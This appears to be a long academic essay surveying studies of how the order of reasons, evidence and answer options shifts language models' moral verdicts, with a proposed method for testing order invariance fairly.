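A moral adviser who holds no office has much less reason than a court to follow past decisions. Suppose a colleague asks you whether to report a friend who has been inflating expense claims, and you say that loyalty comes first. A month later, another colleague asks the same question about another friend, and you now think that honesty matters more. You should say so. Your earlier answer may be evidence, especially if you thought about it more carefully, but it does not commit you to repeating it. You may even owe the first colleague a correction.

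There are exceptions, for much the same reasons as in law. One reason is reliance. If the first colleague stayed silent on your advice and you promised to support them, you have a reason to keep your promise even after changing your mind. Another is equal treatment, when an adviser's verdicts determine what people get. A teacher who has given one student an extension for a family wedding has a reason to give the next student one too, provided the first extension was a reasonable choice. Predictability can also matter if many people plan around an adviser's answers, as they might with a hospital ethics committee, though such a committee is already close to being an institution.

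None of this justifies philosophers in giving Switch a worse score after reading Push. Nobody has relied on the score they gave Push a minute ago, and the people on the tracks are imaginary, so scoring the cases differently treats nobody unfairly. At most, their verdict on Push is evidence about Switch, and they have to show that it is good evidence.

An adviser may also want to look consistent, since people who notice a change of mind may suspect bias or carelessness. That is a reason to explain the change rather than repeat a verdict the adviser no longer believes. An adviser who keeps to an old verdict out of fairness, or because someone relied on it, should say so. Otherwise the person who asked will mistake it for the adviser's present view of what is right.

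## Order effects in language models that judge moral cases

A language model that gives moral advice holds no official position, so it usually has no more reason than a human adviser to follow its earlier verdicts. It has even less reason to change its advice when the same considerations are presented in a different order. Yet several studies published in 2026 found that the order of considerations and the order of options affected language models' answers. Researchers have hardly studied the order of cases, which is the kind at issue in the argument against philosophers.

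### Reasons for and against an action

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of consideration order, reported in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half of them everyday problems and half the kind an AI agent might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one reason against it. In one, someone buying supplies for a charity event asks whether to choose cheap goods made in sweatshops. The reason for is the small budget, and the reason against is that buying them supports unethical labour.

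A script played the user, who in some conversations gave both reasons in the first message and in others gave one, received a reply, and then gave the other. Either reason could come first, and every conversation ended with the user asking what to do. The script also varied whether the user stated an opinion, and whether the user later added a relevant fact or an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since the study appeared in June.

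The models answered in ordinary prose, so Tennant and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn each answer into a score. The scale ran from −1 (don't do it, even more firmly than proposed) to 1 (do it, even more firmly than proposed). Advice to report a problem privately but not publicly would score 0.25, and advice that depended evenly on the circumstances would score 0. Two people also scored 50 answers from each model. They agreed exactly 94% of the time, and Gemini's scores matched theirs 86% of the time. Some of the answers Gemini scored were its own, which could distort comparisons between models. This self-scoring is less likely to have created an order effect, because the scoring instructions did not mention the order in which the user had given the reasons.

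Reversing the order of the reasons changed whether the model recommended the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation most often. On average, the models' advice moved towards the reason the user gave last. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a more favourable recommendation were when the reason for the action came last. A value of 1 would mean that order made no difference.

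| Model | Reasons in separate messages | Both reasons in one message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 |

Suppose a model had a 50% chance of recommending an action when the reason against it came last. If the reasons came in separate messages, putting the reason in favor last would raise that chance to between 60% and 62%. This shift was statistically significant for every model. When both reasons came in one message, the shift was not significant for any model, though flips in opposite directions may have cancelled each other out.

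The flip rates measure something different from the minimum of 19% for philosophers in 2012, though the figures look similar. Tennant and colleagues gave each model every dilemma in both orders, so they could count flips in both directions, but their count also includes any flips that would have happened by chance.

They tried to limit chance variation by setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. But they didn't repeat the conversations with the order unchanged, so we don't know how many verdicts would have flipped anyway. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four older models gave inconsistent verdicts on about 8% of dilemmas when asked the same thing three times at a slightly higher temperature. If the newer models vary that much, a sizeable part of the 13% to 22% is noise. But noise should favour each reason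 equally often, so it can't explain the average shift towards the last reason.

This is a genuine ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense, unlike most of the order effects found in philosophers, because the models gave their final advice after receiving both reasons.

The order in which a user raises considerations may be evidence about the user, which might excuse the models for responding to it. In another of the dilemmas, a guest at an island resort asks whether to expose its managers' unethical practices. A guest who first describes how the resort exploits local people, and then adds that they could just carry on enjoying their holiday, may seem to want permission to stay silent. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that users might raise a consideration late in a conversation to persuade the model. But a guest's wish to stay silent is a poor reason to advise silence about exploitation.

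Deference to the user probably isn't the whole explanation either. When the user stated an opinion outright, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly, but its advice still depended on the order of the reasons. Irrelevant remarks moved the models' average scores by less than 0.03 points, so the models do not respond to just any change in a conversation.

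### Evidence of guilt and innocence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared how the order of evidence affects two OpenAI models and how it affects people. Each of six simplified real Polish criminal cases began with the charges, followed by a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence, in either order. The task was to rate how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). This is a question of fact, not ethics, but that makes the right standard clearer, because an ideal Bayesian learner would give the same final rating in either order.

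The human ratings came from an earlier study in Poland, in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background, gave 715 final ratings. Bessis and colleagues ran each model 720 times on English translations of the cases, starting afresh each time. In about half of the trials, people and models also had to give a provisional rating after the first passage.

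| Who rated the case | Provisional rating | Guilt evidence first | Guilt evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave higher guilt ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. Averaged over the two procedures, the difference was about 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The order effect in GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, was a little over a quarter of the effect in the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and about a third of the effect in people. The human group included professional judges, but its averages combine lawyers with lay people, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 compares with judges alone.

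Two models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released after GPT-5.2, still had a clear order effect in Tennant and colleagues' conversations, though on a different task.

Asking for a provisional rating made the order effect larger in people and in both models. Tennant and colleagues similarly found that order mattered more when the model replied between the two reasons. Neither study shows whether the larger effect comes from the reply itself or from splitting the material into two parts.

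Giving a provisional rating also raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating, whichever passage came first. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may be anchoring on its earlier answer. Anchoring could explain the rise when the evidence of guilt came first, because the provisional rating would then tend to be high, but it doesn't explain the rise when the evidence of innocence came first.

Bessis and colleagues then tried to reduce the order effect by changing the models' instructions. They told the models in one version to act as an impartial legal expert, in another to take their time and reason carefully, and in a third to be ready to justify their rating with details from the case. For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully reduced the order effect by 0.32 points, which left most of it in place, and the other two made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, neither of the first two instructions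 helped, and the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased the effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it.

Philosophers in the 2015 study also got no detectable benefit from instructions to reflect. But the models had less opportunity to reflect, because they had to answer with only a number and so could not work through the evidence in their answers. Bessis and colleagues chose not to ask for written reasoning because it would have added another step between the evidence and the rating.

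### The order of the answers

Order effects are harder to excuse when only the positions of the possible answers change. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, then asked again with the acts in reverse order. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers used six sets of seven acts, ranging from severe to mild, with 21 pairs in each set.

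Between January and April, Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Some of these models had successors by the time the study was published in November. The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude because they needed the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which Anthropic does not provide.

Wasson and colleagues mainly asked whether the models' choices were transitive. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking from worst to least bad fits its choices. They labelled the two acts "1" and "2" and recorded the probability that the model would begin its answer with each number. They treated an act as worse if its number had a probability of at least 50%. Unlike Tennant and colleagues' method, reading the probabilities directly avoids the chance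 variation in written answers.

Testing five models on six sets gave 30 comparisons between the two orders. In 26 of them, swapping the acts changed the model's ranking or which of its choices violated transitivity. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of the six sets. DeepSeek gave the same result for one set, and the other three models for none. In eight comparisons, the model's choices fitted a ranking in one order but not in the other.

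Some of the changes were absurd. In one order, Grok ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven people, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team as the least bad. In the other order, Grok ranked the coach's wife as worse than the woman who runs over the squirrel. The person it ranked worst was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman he is meeting.

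But 26 out of 30 is less alarming than it sounds, because a ranking counts as different if even one of its 21 pairs flips. If pairs flipped independently, with a 9% chance each, the share of sets with at least one flip would be

1 − 0.91²¹ ≈ 0.86,

or about 26 out of 30. So the headline figure is compatible with a flip rate below the ones Tennant and colleagues found, although Grok's rankings show that some sets changed much more than this.

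Many of the choices were also close. The model favoured one act in every pair with a probability of at least 90% in only 8 of the 60 sets of choices (30 in each order), and six of those eight were GPT-5.2's. A model that is almost evenly divided can easily change its answer when the acts swap places. Such a change matters less if the acts are about equally wrong, since the question did not allow a tie. The models also had to answer without reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

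Training can make a model less sensitive to option order without improving its moral judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments with its own scores as the reward. Reversing the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But when given each side's account of a conflict in turn, the model still favored the side telling the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. It also accepted users' misleading or one-sided framing slightly more often.

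*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested option order on the trolley cases Switch and Push, using four OpenAI models that are now old. The models answered each question in a separate request. The standard version told the model to answer "Yes or No", and another version said "No or Yes". The table shows how often the models said that the user should act, out of 100 requests for each version.

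| Model | Switch, "Yes or No" | Switch, "No or Yes" | Push, "Yes or No" | Push, "No or Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 6% |

Option order made little difference to how often the models approved of either act, but it made more difference to how often they condemned pushing. When "No" came first, o3 answered no to Push 66% of the time instead of 40%, and o3-mini did so 46% of the time instead of 12%. Both models also gave fewer refusals.

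Other changes had larger effects. GPT-4o approved of throwing the switch 14% of the time when the question was "Should I pull the lever?", but 99% of the time when the question was whether doing so was morally permissible. Himmelreich attributes most of the difference to safety training, which makes the model reluctant to give advice. Even with identical wording, GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. This is another reason to repeat each order several times, and to alternate the orders instead of finishing one before starting the other.

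A model can give the same answer every time without understanding the case, so a stable answer isn't always a sign of good judgment. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to Switch in every version Himmelreich tried, including one that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), an early GPT model answered that pushing was impermissible in all 1,030 runs with the answer options in one order, and in more than 99% of runs with the order reversed.

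### Verdict before explanation

Researchers can also change the order of what the model writes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compared a prompt that asked for a verdict and then an explanation with one that asked for the explanation first. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released by early 2025.

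Across 100 posts and four models, 22.8% of verdicts differed between the two prompts. The rate ranged from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen2.5-72B. When the prompt stayed the same, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of posts.

The gap between 22.8% and 8.3% probably exaggerates the effect of order, because the two figures come from different mixes of posts. The 8.3% comes from the full collection, in which more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were very stable. For the 22.8%, the researchers chose equal numbers of posts from the four types of verdict, so a quarter of the sample were posts where GPT-4.1 had blamed nobody. In the study's other tests, verdicts that blamed nobody were about six times as likely to flip as verdicts that blamed the other party.

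The order also affected whom the models blamed. When the verdict came first, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases, the highest rate for any prompt. They blamed exactly one side, rather than both or neither, in 71.0% of cases when the verdict came first and in 67.2% when the explanation came first.

This change may not be an error. A model that writes its explanation first can use it to reach a verdict, while an explanation written afterwards can't affect the verdict. The comparison is therefore partly between a quick verdict and a considered one, and we often expect people's verdicts to change when they think for longer. If writing the explanation first helps a model notice that both sides behaved badly, its verdict may be better.

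Extra thinking doesn't seem to fully explain why swapping the verdict and explanation changes verdicts, though. Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the format of the prompt. For the original four models, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the developer's background instructions changed 22.5% of verdicts. This is almost exactly the effect of swapping verdict and explanation, even though moving the instructions gives the model no extra chance to think.

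### Switch and Push in one conversation

The closest counterpart to the experiments on philosophers would be to ask a model about Switch and then Push in one conversation, and about Push and then Switch in another. No published study appears to have done this. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which tested models on dilemmas about honesty, notes that people often judge a bad act less harshly after a worse one. It lists as a limitation that it presented each dilemma separately and so could not show whether models do the same.

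The closest evidence comes from *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which gave eight models a story about someone's earlier good or bad act and then asked for a choice in a new situation. The choice usually shifted in the same moral direction as the earlier act, so a good act made another good one more likely. Good acts generally had a larger effect than bad ones. OLMo 1B, one of the smallest models, showed no effect from either.

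If models treat verdicts in the same way, condemning Push should make them more likely to condemn throwing the switch, as it does in people. But the models in this experiment read about an earlier act, whereas a model that has just judged Push has its own verdict in the conversation. When the researchers attributed the earlier act to a different person, its effect shrank in four models, which suggests that those models were partly keeping a character's behaviour consistent. In three models the other person's act still shifted the choice, which looks more like a general influence of whatever the model has just read.

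*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that earlier questions had little influence on models' later answers. The study asked models how responsible patients were for their own illnesses and who should receive treatment. The researchers compared answers given in one long session, where a question about smoking might affect the answer to a later one about alcohol, with answers given separately. In one scenario, the average difference across four rating questions was only 0.04 points. In another, the long session led to slightly stronger agreement that patients were responsible for their behaviour, but the study's main conclusions held either way.

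This is reassuring about carryover between similar medical questions, but the study didn't reverse the order of the questions. Switch and Push also differ more than two questions about patients' habits do, and in people a large difference between the usual verdicts seems to be one of the conditions for an order effect.

Researchers who compare a conversation with a single question also need to keep the question format the same. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, gave 11 older models a choice between keeping money and spending it to reduce another person's electric shocks. The models kept an average of £0.36 when they made one decision about the whole situation, but £7.28 when they decided trial by trial. The one-off question was what the model would choose to do, while the trial-by-trial question was how much it would spend, so the difference may come partly from the question format and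 not from the sequence of decisions.

A test of case order would also need a sensitive scale. In Himmelreich's experiment, all four models approved of throwing the switch at least 94% of the time when the prompt described the case in full, and GPT-4o never approved of pushing. If reading Push first made one of these models slightly less favourable to throwing the switch, a yes-or-no question would probably miss the change. The 7-point scale that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers could detect it, and would also show how often a model gives the two cases the same score in each order.

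## Whether order invariance is a fair test of an AI judge

Order effects in a language model matter more if people treat the model as a moral expert, and some research encourages them to. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. 900 people rated the two on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The raters found GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct", as Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports. Dillion and colleagues wrote that language models had in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

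### What readers' ratings measure

The word "perceived" in the paper's title is important because ratings measure what readers think of the advice, not whether it is right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that someone reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about long and hard. Readers may also be responding to style, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues in reply to a similar study that compared a model's answers with undergraduates'.

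Ratings are still some evidence, because people can recognise a good argument that they couldn't have produced, and ratings from better judges would be stronger evidence. Christian Terwiesch and colleagues included ethics experts among their raters and found no significant difference between the perceived value of GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. But experts' ratings are only as good as the experts' own moral judgment, which the order experiments give reason to doubt.

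Ratings also can't reveal order effects, because a reader who sees one well-written answer can't tell whether the model would have recommended the opposite if the user had mentioned the same facts in another order. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maximilian Maier warned that highly rated advice is not necessarily sounder. Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder had found that the phrasing of the question affected models' answers to moral dilemmas far more than it affected people's. In Llama 3.1, the biases appeared in the version fine-tuned as a chatbot but not in the version without fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so the same training may produce both high ratings and inconsistent verdicts.

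### The argument with models in place of philosophers

The critics' first premise was that philosophers' verdicts vary with the order in which they see cases. Nobody has properly tested models for this, but their verdicts do vary with the order of the considerations they are given. In the conversations Tennant and colleagues studied, 13% to 22% of recommendations flipped when the user gave the same two reasons in reverse order.

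The second premise then becomes that the order of the reasons has no bearing on what is right. This is easier to defend than the original premise because the models had both reasons by the time they gave their final advice. Their order effects come from the order itself, so the evidence on this point is stronger against the models than against philosophers. The only comparable result for philosophers appeared in 2012 but not in 2015.

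Reversing the order of the reasons is also a cleaner test than adding irrelevant material. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories before moral questions, and some models' judgments shifted by 30% or more. Most of these models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1. But Shaw and colleagues admit that people can dispute what counts as morally irrelevant. A story about a foul smell might be a clue to the user's mood, whereas two orders of the same reasons contain the same information about the dilemma.

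The third premise, that a judgment is unreliable to the extent that it varies with something irrelevant, applies unchanged to models. If each dilemma has one right answer, flip rates of 13% to 22% imply average error rates of at least half that, or 6.5% to 11%. This holds even if chance caused some of the flips, because one of two contradictory answers is still wrong.

The comparative premises are weaker. For models, premise 5 would be that they vary no less than people do, and the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.2's ratings of guilt depended on the order of the evidence about a third as much as people's did, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder found models more sensitive than people to phrasing. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in models or in people. Premise 4, that superior judges should vary less, is no stronger for models than it was for philosophers.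 The argument therefore supports the conclusion that models' moral verdicts are unreliable to some extent, but not that they are no better than people's.

### How a model differs from a philosopher

Models are trained on the trolley literature, which makes Rini's familiarity problem worse. A model that gives the usual verdict on Switch in every order may be reasoning to that verdict each time or repeating its training data. Julia Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these two possibilities apart the facsimile problem, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Memorization should make verdicts more stable, so finding an order effect on a famous case is more informative than finding none.

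One model also advises many people. Philosophers encounter the cases in different orders, so some of the resulting errors may cancel out across the profession, but a model's errors won't if its users tend to present things in the same order. Suppose a million people describe dilemmas on which a model recommends acting half the time when the reason against acting comes last. If they all put the reason for acting last instead, an effect of the size Tennant and colleagues found would lead the model to recommend acting to about 100,000 more of them. Users who learned of the effect could also get the advice they wanted by putting the reason they favour last.

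A model's operator can start a new conversation for every case, or present the same cases in several orders and combine the answers. People should therefore judge whether to trust the whole procedure, not just the model. If the procedure always uses both orders, its verdicts may be order-invariant even when the model is order-sensitive. This is an advantage over human judges, but only when the operator uses such a procedure.

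### Moral verdicts and sums

Tennant and colleagues argue that a model shows that its reasoning is flawed, and not only unreliable, when its moral verdict changes with an arbitrary change in presentation. Similarly, if a model answers that 3 + 1 is 4 and that 1 + 3 is 5, we know without reading its working that it has failed at arithmetic.

The comparison depends partly on the fact that order makes no difference to a sum. This isn't true of all arithmetic, since 3 − 1 and 1 − 3 are different, so we need a reason to think that weighing moral considerations is like adding. We have a good reason for final verdicts, because an ideal learner ends with the same opinion whichever piece of evidence came first. Learning can therefore explain why different orders produce different verdicts halfway through a conversation, but not why they do so at the end.

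Reflective equilibrium is a slightly better excuse for order effects, because people who follow that method may reach different positions depending on the order in which they consider things. But the order matters mainly because people can't consider everything at once, whereas a model given two short reasons can compare them directly.

Precedent does not excuse the order effect, because the models' final verdicts leaned towards the last reason they were given. A model that followed its first reply as precedent would have kept the advice it gave after one reason, so its final verdict would have leaned towards the first.

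The two conversations differed in more than order, because the model replied between the reasons. Its reply to the reason for acting may have raised a consideration that did not come up in the other conversation, so that its final verdicts rested on different material. That would help explain the flip, but a good adviser should notice an important consideration whichever reason the user mentions first.

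Every sum also has one right answer. Tennant and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. In some dilemmas the reasons may be balanced, so that either choice is permissible, though disagreement alone doesn't show this, since one side may be mistaken. Such a dilemma would be more like a request for a number whose square is 4, which someone could answer with 2 on Monday and −2 on Tuesday without making a mistake.

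A model can still be overconfident about a balanced dilemma. It could have reflected the balance by scoring 0, the midpoint of Tennant and colleagues' scale, in both orders. If it firmly recommends acting under one order and firmly recommends against it under the other, at least one answer is overconfident. A change from a slight preference for acting to a slight preference against it is only a small error, but the flip rate counts both changes equally.

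Many flips are probably small changes near the midpoint, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that verdicts flipped most often on dilemmas where the model had already given different answers to the same question. The comparison with arithmetic is too harsh for these flips, though it is fair for firm reversals. Even near the midpoint, a steady lean towards the last reason is worse than tossing a coin, because in a dispute between two people it would favour whoever spoke second.

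### Four judges

A judge can also pass a test of order invariance without any moral ability, for example by answering "no" to everything. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, point out that a model giving generic, template-like answers would look perfectly stable.

To see how far stability and accuracy can come apart, suppose that we know the right answers to 100 test cases. In half of them the act is permissible, and in the other half it is wrong. Each test case has a companion case, which comes after it in one order and before it in the other. The judge gives a first verdict on each test case on reaching it, and a final verdict after seeing both cases. Four judges take the test:

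- The constant judge always answers that the act is wrong.
- The order-sensitive judge is right about 90 cases in either order. It is right about the other 10 in only one order, and never revises a verdict.
- The learning judge is right about 70 cases before seeing the companion, and about those and 20 more afterwards. It revises its earlier verdicts accordingly.
- The random judge tosses a coin every time.

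| Judge | Flip rate when the same order is repeated | Flip rate between orders, first verdicts | Flip rate between orders, final verdicts | Accuracy of final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Order-sensitive | 0% | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| Learning | 0% | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The most accurate judge has a higher final flip rate than the constant judge, which is no more accurate than a coin toss. First verdicts also make the learning judge seem twice as unstable as the order-sensitive judge, although all its changes are improvements. The random judge flips half the time whether or not the order changes, so its flips are not an order effect. Strictly speaking, it is order invariant, because it gives each verdict equally often in either order.

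A flip rate does limit how accurate a judge can be. If the verdict flips on a share f of cases, the judge is right exactly half the time on those cases, so its average accuracy is

at least f/2 and at most 1 − f/2.

The highest flip rate in Tennant and colleagues' study was 22%. A model with that rate cannot have near-perfect judgment, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 11% to 89%.

Kilov and colleagues call invariance necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out what matters morally in a situation. But it is necessary only for perfect judgment, as the example of the order-sensitive judge shows. Their own test allowed some variation. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without irrelevant stories, details or earlier conversations, and measured how similar the lists were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum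 of 1. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

This is encouraging, since it suggests that an unrelated conversation does little to change what a model notices. But a model could list the same features of Push each time and still change its verdict, just as two people can list the same features and disagree about whether to push.

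### A fair test

A test of order effects should let the learning judge pass and catch the constant one. For Switch and Push, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Present the cases in each order in separate conversations, and ask for a verdict and a reason after each case.
2. After both cases, ask for final verdicts on both, and make clear that the model may keep or change its earlier answers.
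3. Run each order several times.
4. Take the reason the model gave in one order and put it to the model in the other.
5. Include cases in which a relevant fact changes, so that a good judge's verdict should change too.

Only the final verdicts count as evidence of a genuine ordering effect. The first verdicts are still worth recording because they show whether the model revised any of them. If the verdicts differ between orders at first but agree at the end, the model behaved like the learning judge.

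The invitation to revise should be neutral, because "Are you sure?" might lead a model to change a good answer. A model's earlier verdict may also influence its later one, so researchers should run a version of the test that asks only for final verdicts. GPT-5.2's order effect was larger when it had to give a provisional rating.

Repeating the same order is the only way to tell how many verdicts change by chance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, trivial edits to a dilemma changed 7.5% of verdicts. But models also gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when the wording stayed the same, so the edits may have made almost no difference.

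The calculation takes some care. Suppose that a model approves of throwing the switch with probability p in one order and q in the other. Two answers from different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers from the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives

disagreement between orders − disagreement within orders = (p − q)².

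Suppose an AI judge gives a particular verdict 60% of the time in one order and 50% of the time in the other. Two answers from different orders will disagree 50% of the time, and two answers from the same order will disagree 49% of the time on average. Nearly all the flips are due to chance, yet the model has a 10-point order effect. A high flip rate can therefore exaggerate an order effect, even though a real effect may raise the rate only slightly above chance. Researchers should report the average shift along with the flip rate.

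*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version of this method. The researchers studied models that choose the better of two responses. They varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the responses and the number of repeated calls to estimate how much of a judge's inconsistency came from each source. Chance accounted for 76% of all disagreement in one model and 88% in another, while order was the largest source in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3.

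Their results also show why setting a model's temperature to zero, as Tennant and colleagues did, can't replace repeating each prompt. Lowering the temperature to zero made a Qwen model far more consistent when it received the same prompt again, but made its verdicts depend nearly five times as much on the wording. The same could happen with order. A model that approves 52% of the time in one order and 48% in the other has an order effect of only 4 points, but if it always gives its most likely answer, its verdict will flip every time the order changes. The effect is less direct in models that reason at length before giving a verdict, but a flip rate measured at zero temperature may still make a slight preference look like a firm one.

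Researchers can test whether a model accepts the same reason in both orders, which no flip rate can measure. Suppose a model condemns throwing the switch after reading Push, because doing so kills someone who was in no danger, but approves when Switch comes first. Researchers can present that reason to the model in the conversation where it approved. If the model accepts the reason and changes its verdict, it had overlooked something it treats as important. If it rejects the reason there, despite having relied on it in the other order, the reason doesn't explain why the verdicts differ. This is Scanlon's test for two people who disagree, applied to one model in two conversations.

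Models sometimes give in to any challenge, so researchers should also try a bad reason, and should not present either reason as the user's opinion. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a related method, which puts critical questions to each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should break down under such questions.

The cases with a changed fact are meant to detect the constant judge. Tennant and colleagues included similar cases. For example, after a model had advised a resort guest to expose the managers' unethical practices, the guest might add that there was no WiFi and they were leaving in two hours. In everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the models' average advice by up to 0.66 on the scale from −1 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6's advice changed least, and in dilemmas for AI agents it hardly changed when the new fact favoured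 acting. That could be stubbornness or well-founded caution about AI agents taking drastic action. Deciding which it is requires a view about the right answer, which a measure of consistency can't provide.

### Separating the verdict from the answer format

Researchers should check whether a flip comes from the answer format before they attribute it to the model's moral judgment. Haonan Huang developed a method for this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, first released in July 2026. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" endorses the act, uses the word "yes", and picks the option in a certain position, and any of these could explain the answer.

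Huang asked ten models about 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an act, and others whether it opposed the same act. Some listed "yes" first, and others listed "no" first. A model with a settled view should support the act equally often under both questions, by answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Let d be the difference between its support under "approve" and its support under "oppose". A positive d is a pull towards "yes", and a negative d is a pull towards "no". The largest possible pull is 1 in either direction. If d₁ is the difference when "yes" comes first and d₂ is the difference when "no" comes first, then

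word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Swapping the order of the options reverses a preference for a position but not a preference for a word. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, d₁ was −0.91, the sum of a word effect of −0.70 towards "no" and a position effect of −0.21 towards the second option. Someone who had asked only one version of the question might have concluded that the model disapproved of these acts, when its answers mostly reflected a preference for the word "no".

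Swapping the words and positions doesn't catch a model's tendency to agree with whatever statement the question contains. Such a model can affirm both that it approves of an act and that it opposes the act. To detect this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the question, the order and which label stood for which answer. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning turned off, had a word effect close to zero but a pull of 0.42 towards affirming. An ordinary test with balanced questions would have ranked it among the least biased models.

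Huang also measured each model's moral view without yes-or-no questions. In one version, the model rated each course of action on numerical scales, some reversed. In another, the model wrote its decision in its own words, and a second model recorded which course it had chosen. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the typical correlation between the written decisions and the numerical ratings was 0.87. So most models had fairly stable views on these dilemmas, but the yes-or-no format partly hid those views.

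The format mattered most where a model was nearly undecided. Gemini 3 Flash looked unbiased in one comparison partly because it was nearly undecided on only three of the dilemmas. A fair test therefore needs some dilemmas on which the judge is nearly undecided. Otherwise, a judge can seem stable just because the questions were easy for it.

The method is a good defence against findings like Wasson and colleagues', where swapping two acts changed which one the model ranked as worse, because such flips may be due more to the forced choice than to the model's moral judgment. It doesn't answer Tennant and colleagues' findings, since the models they tested already responded in their own words and the order of the reasons still affected the advice. Huang acknowledges that the method also doesn't show that a model's stable view is correct.

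### Averaging over orders

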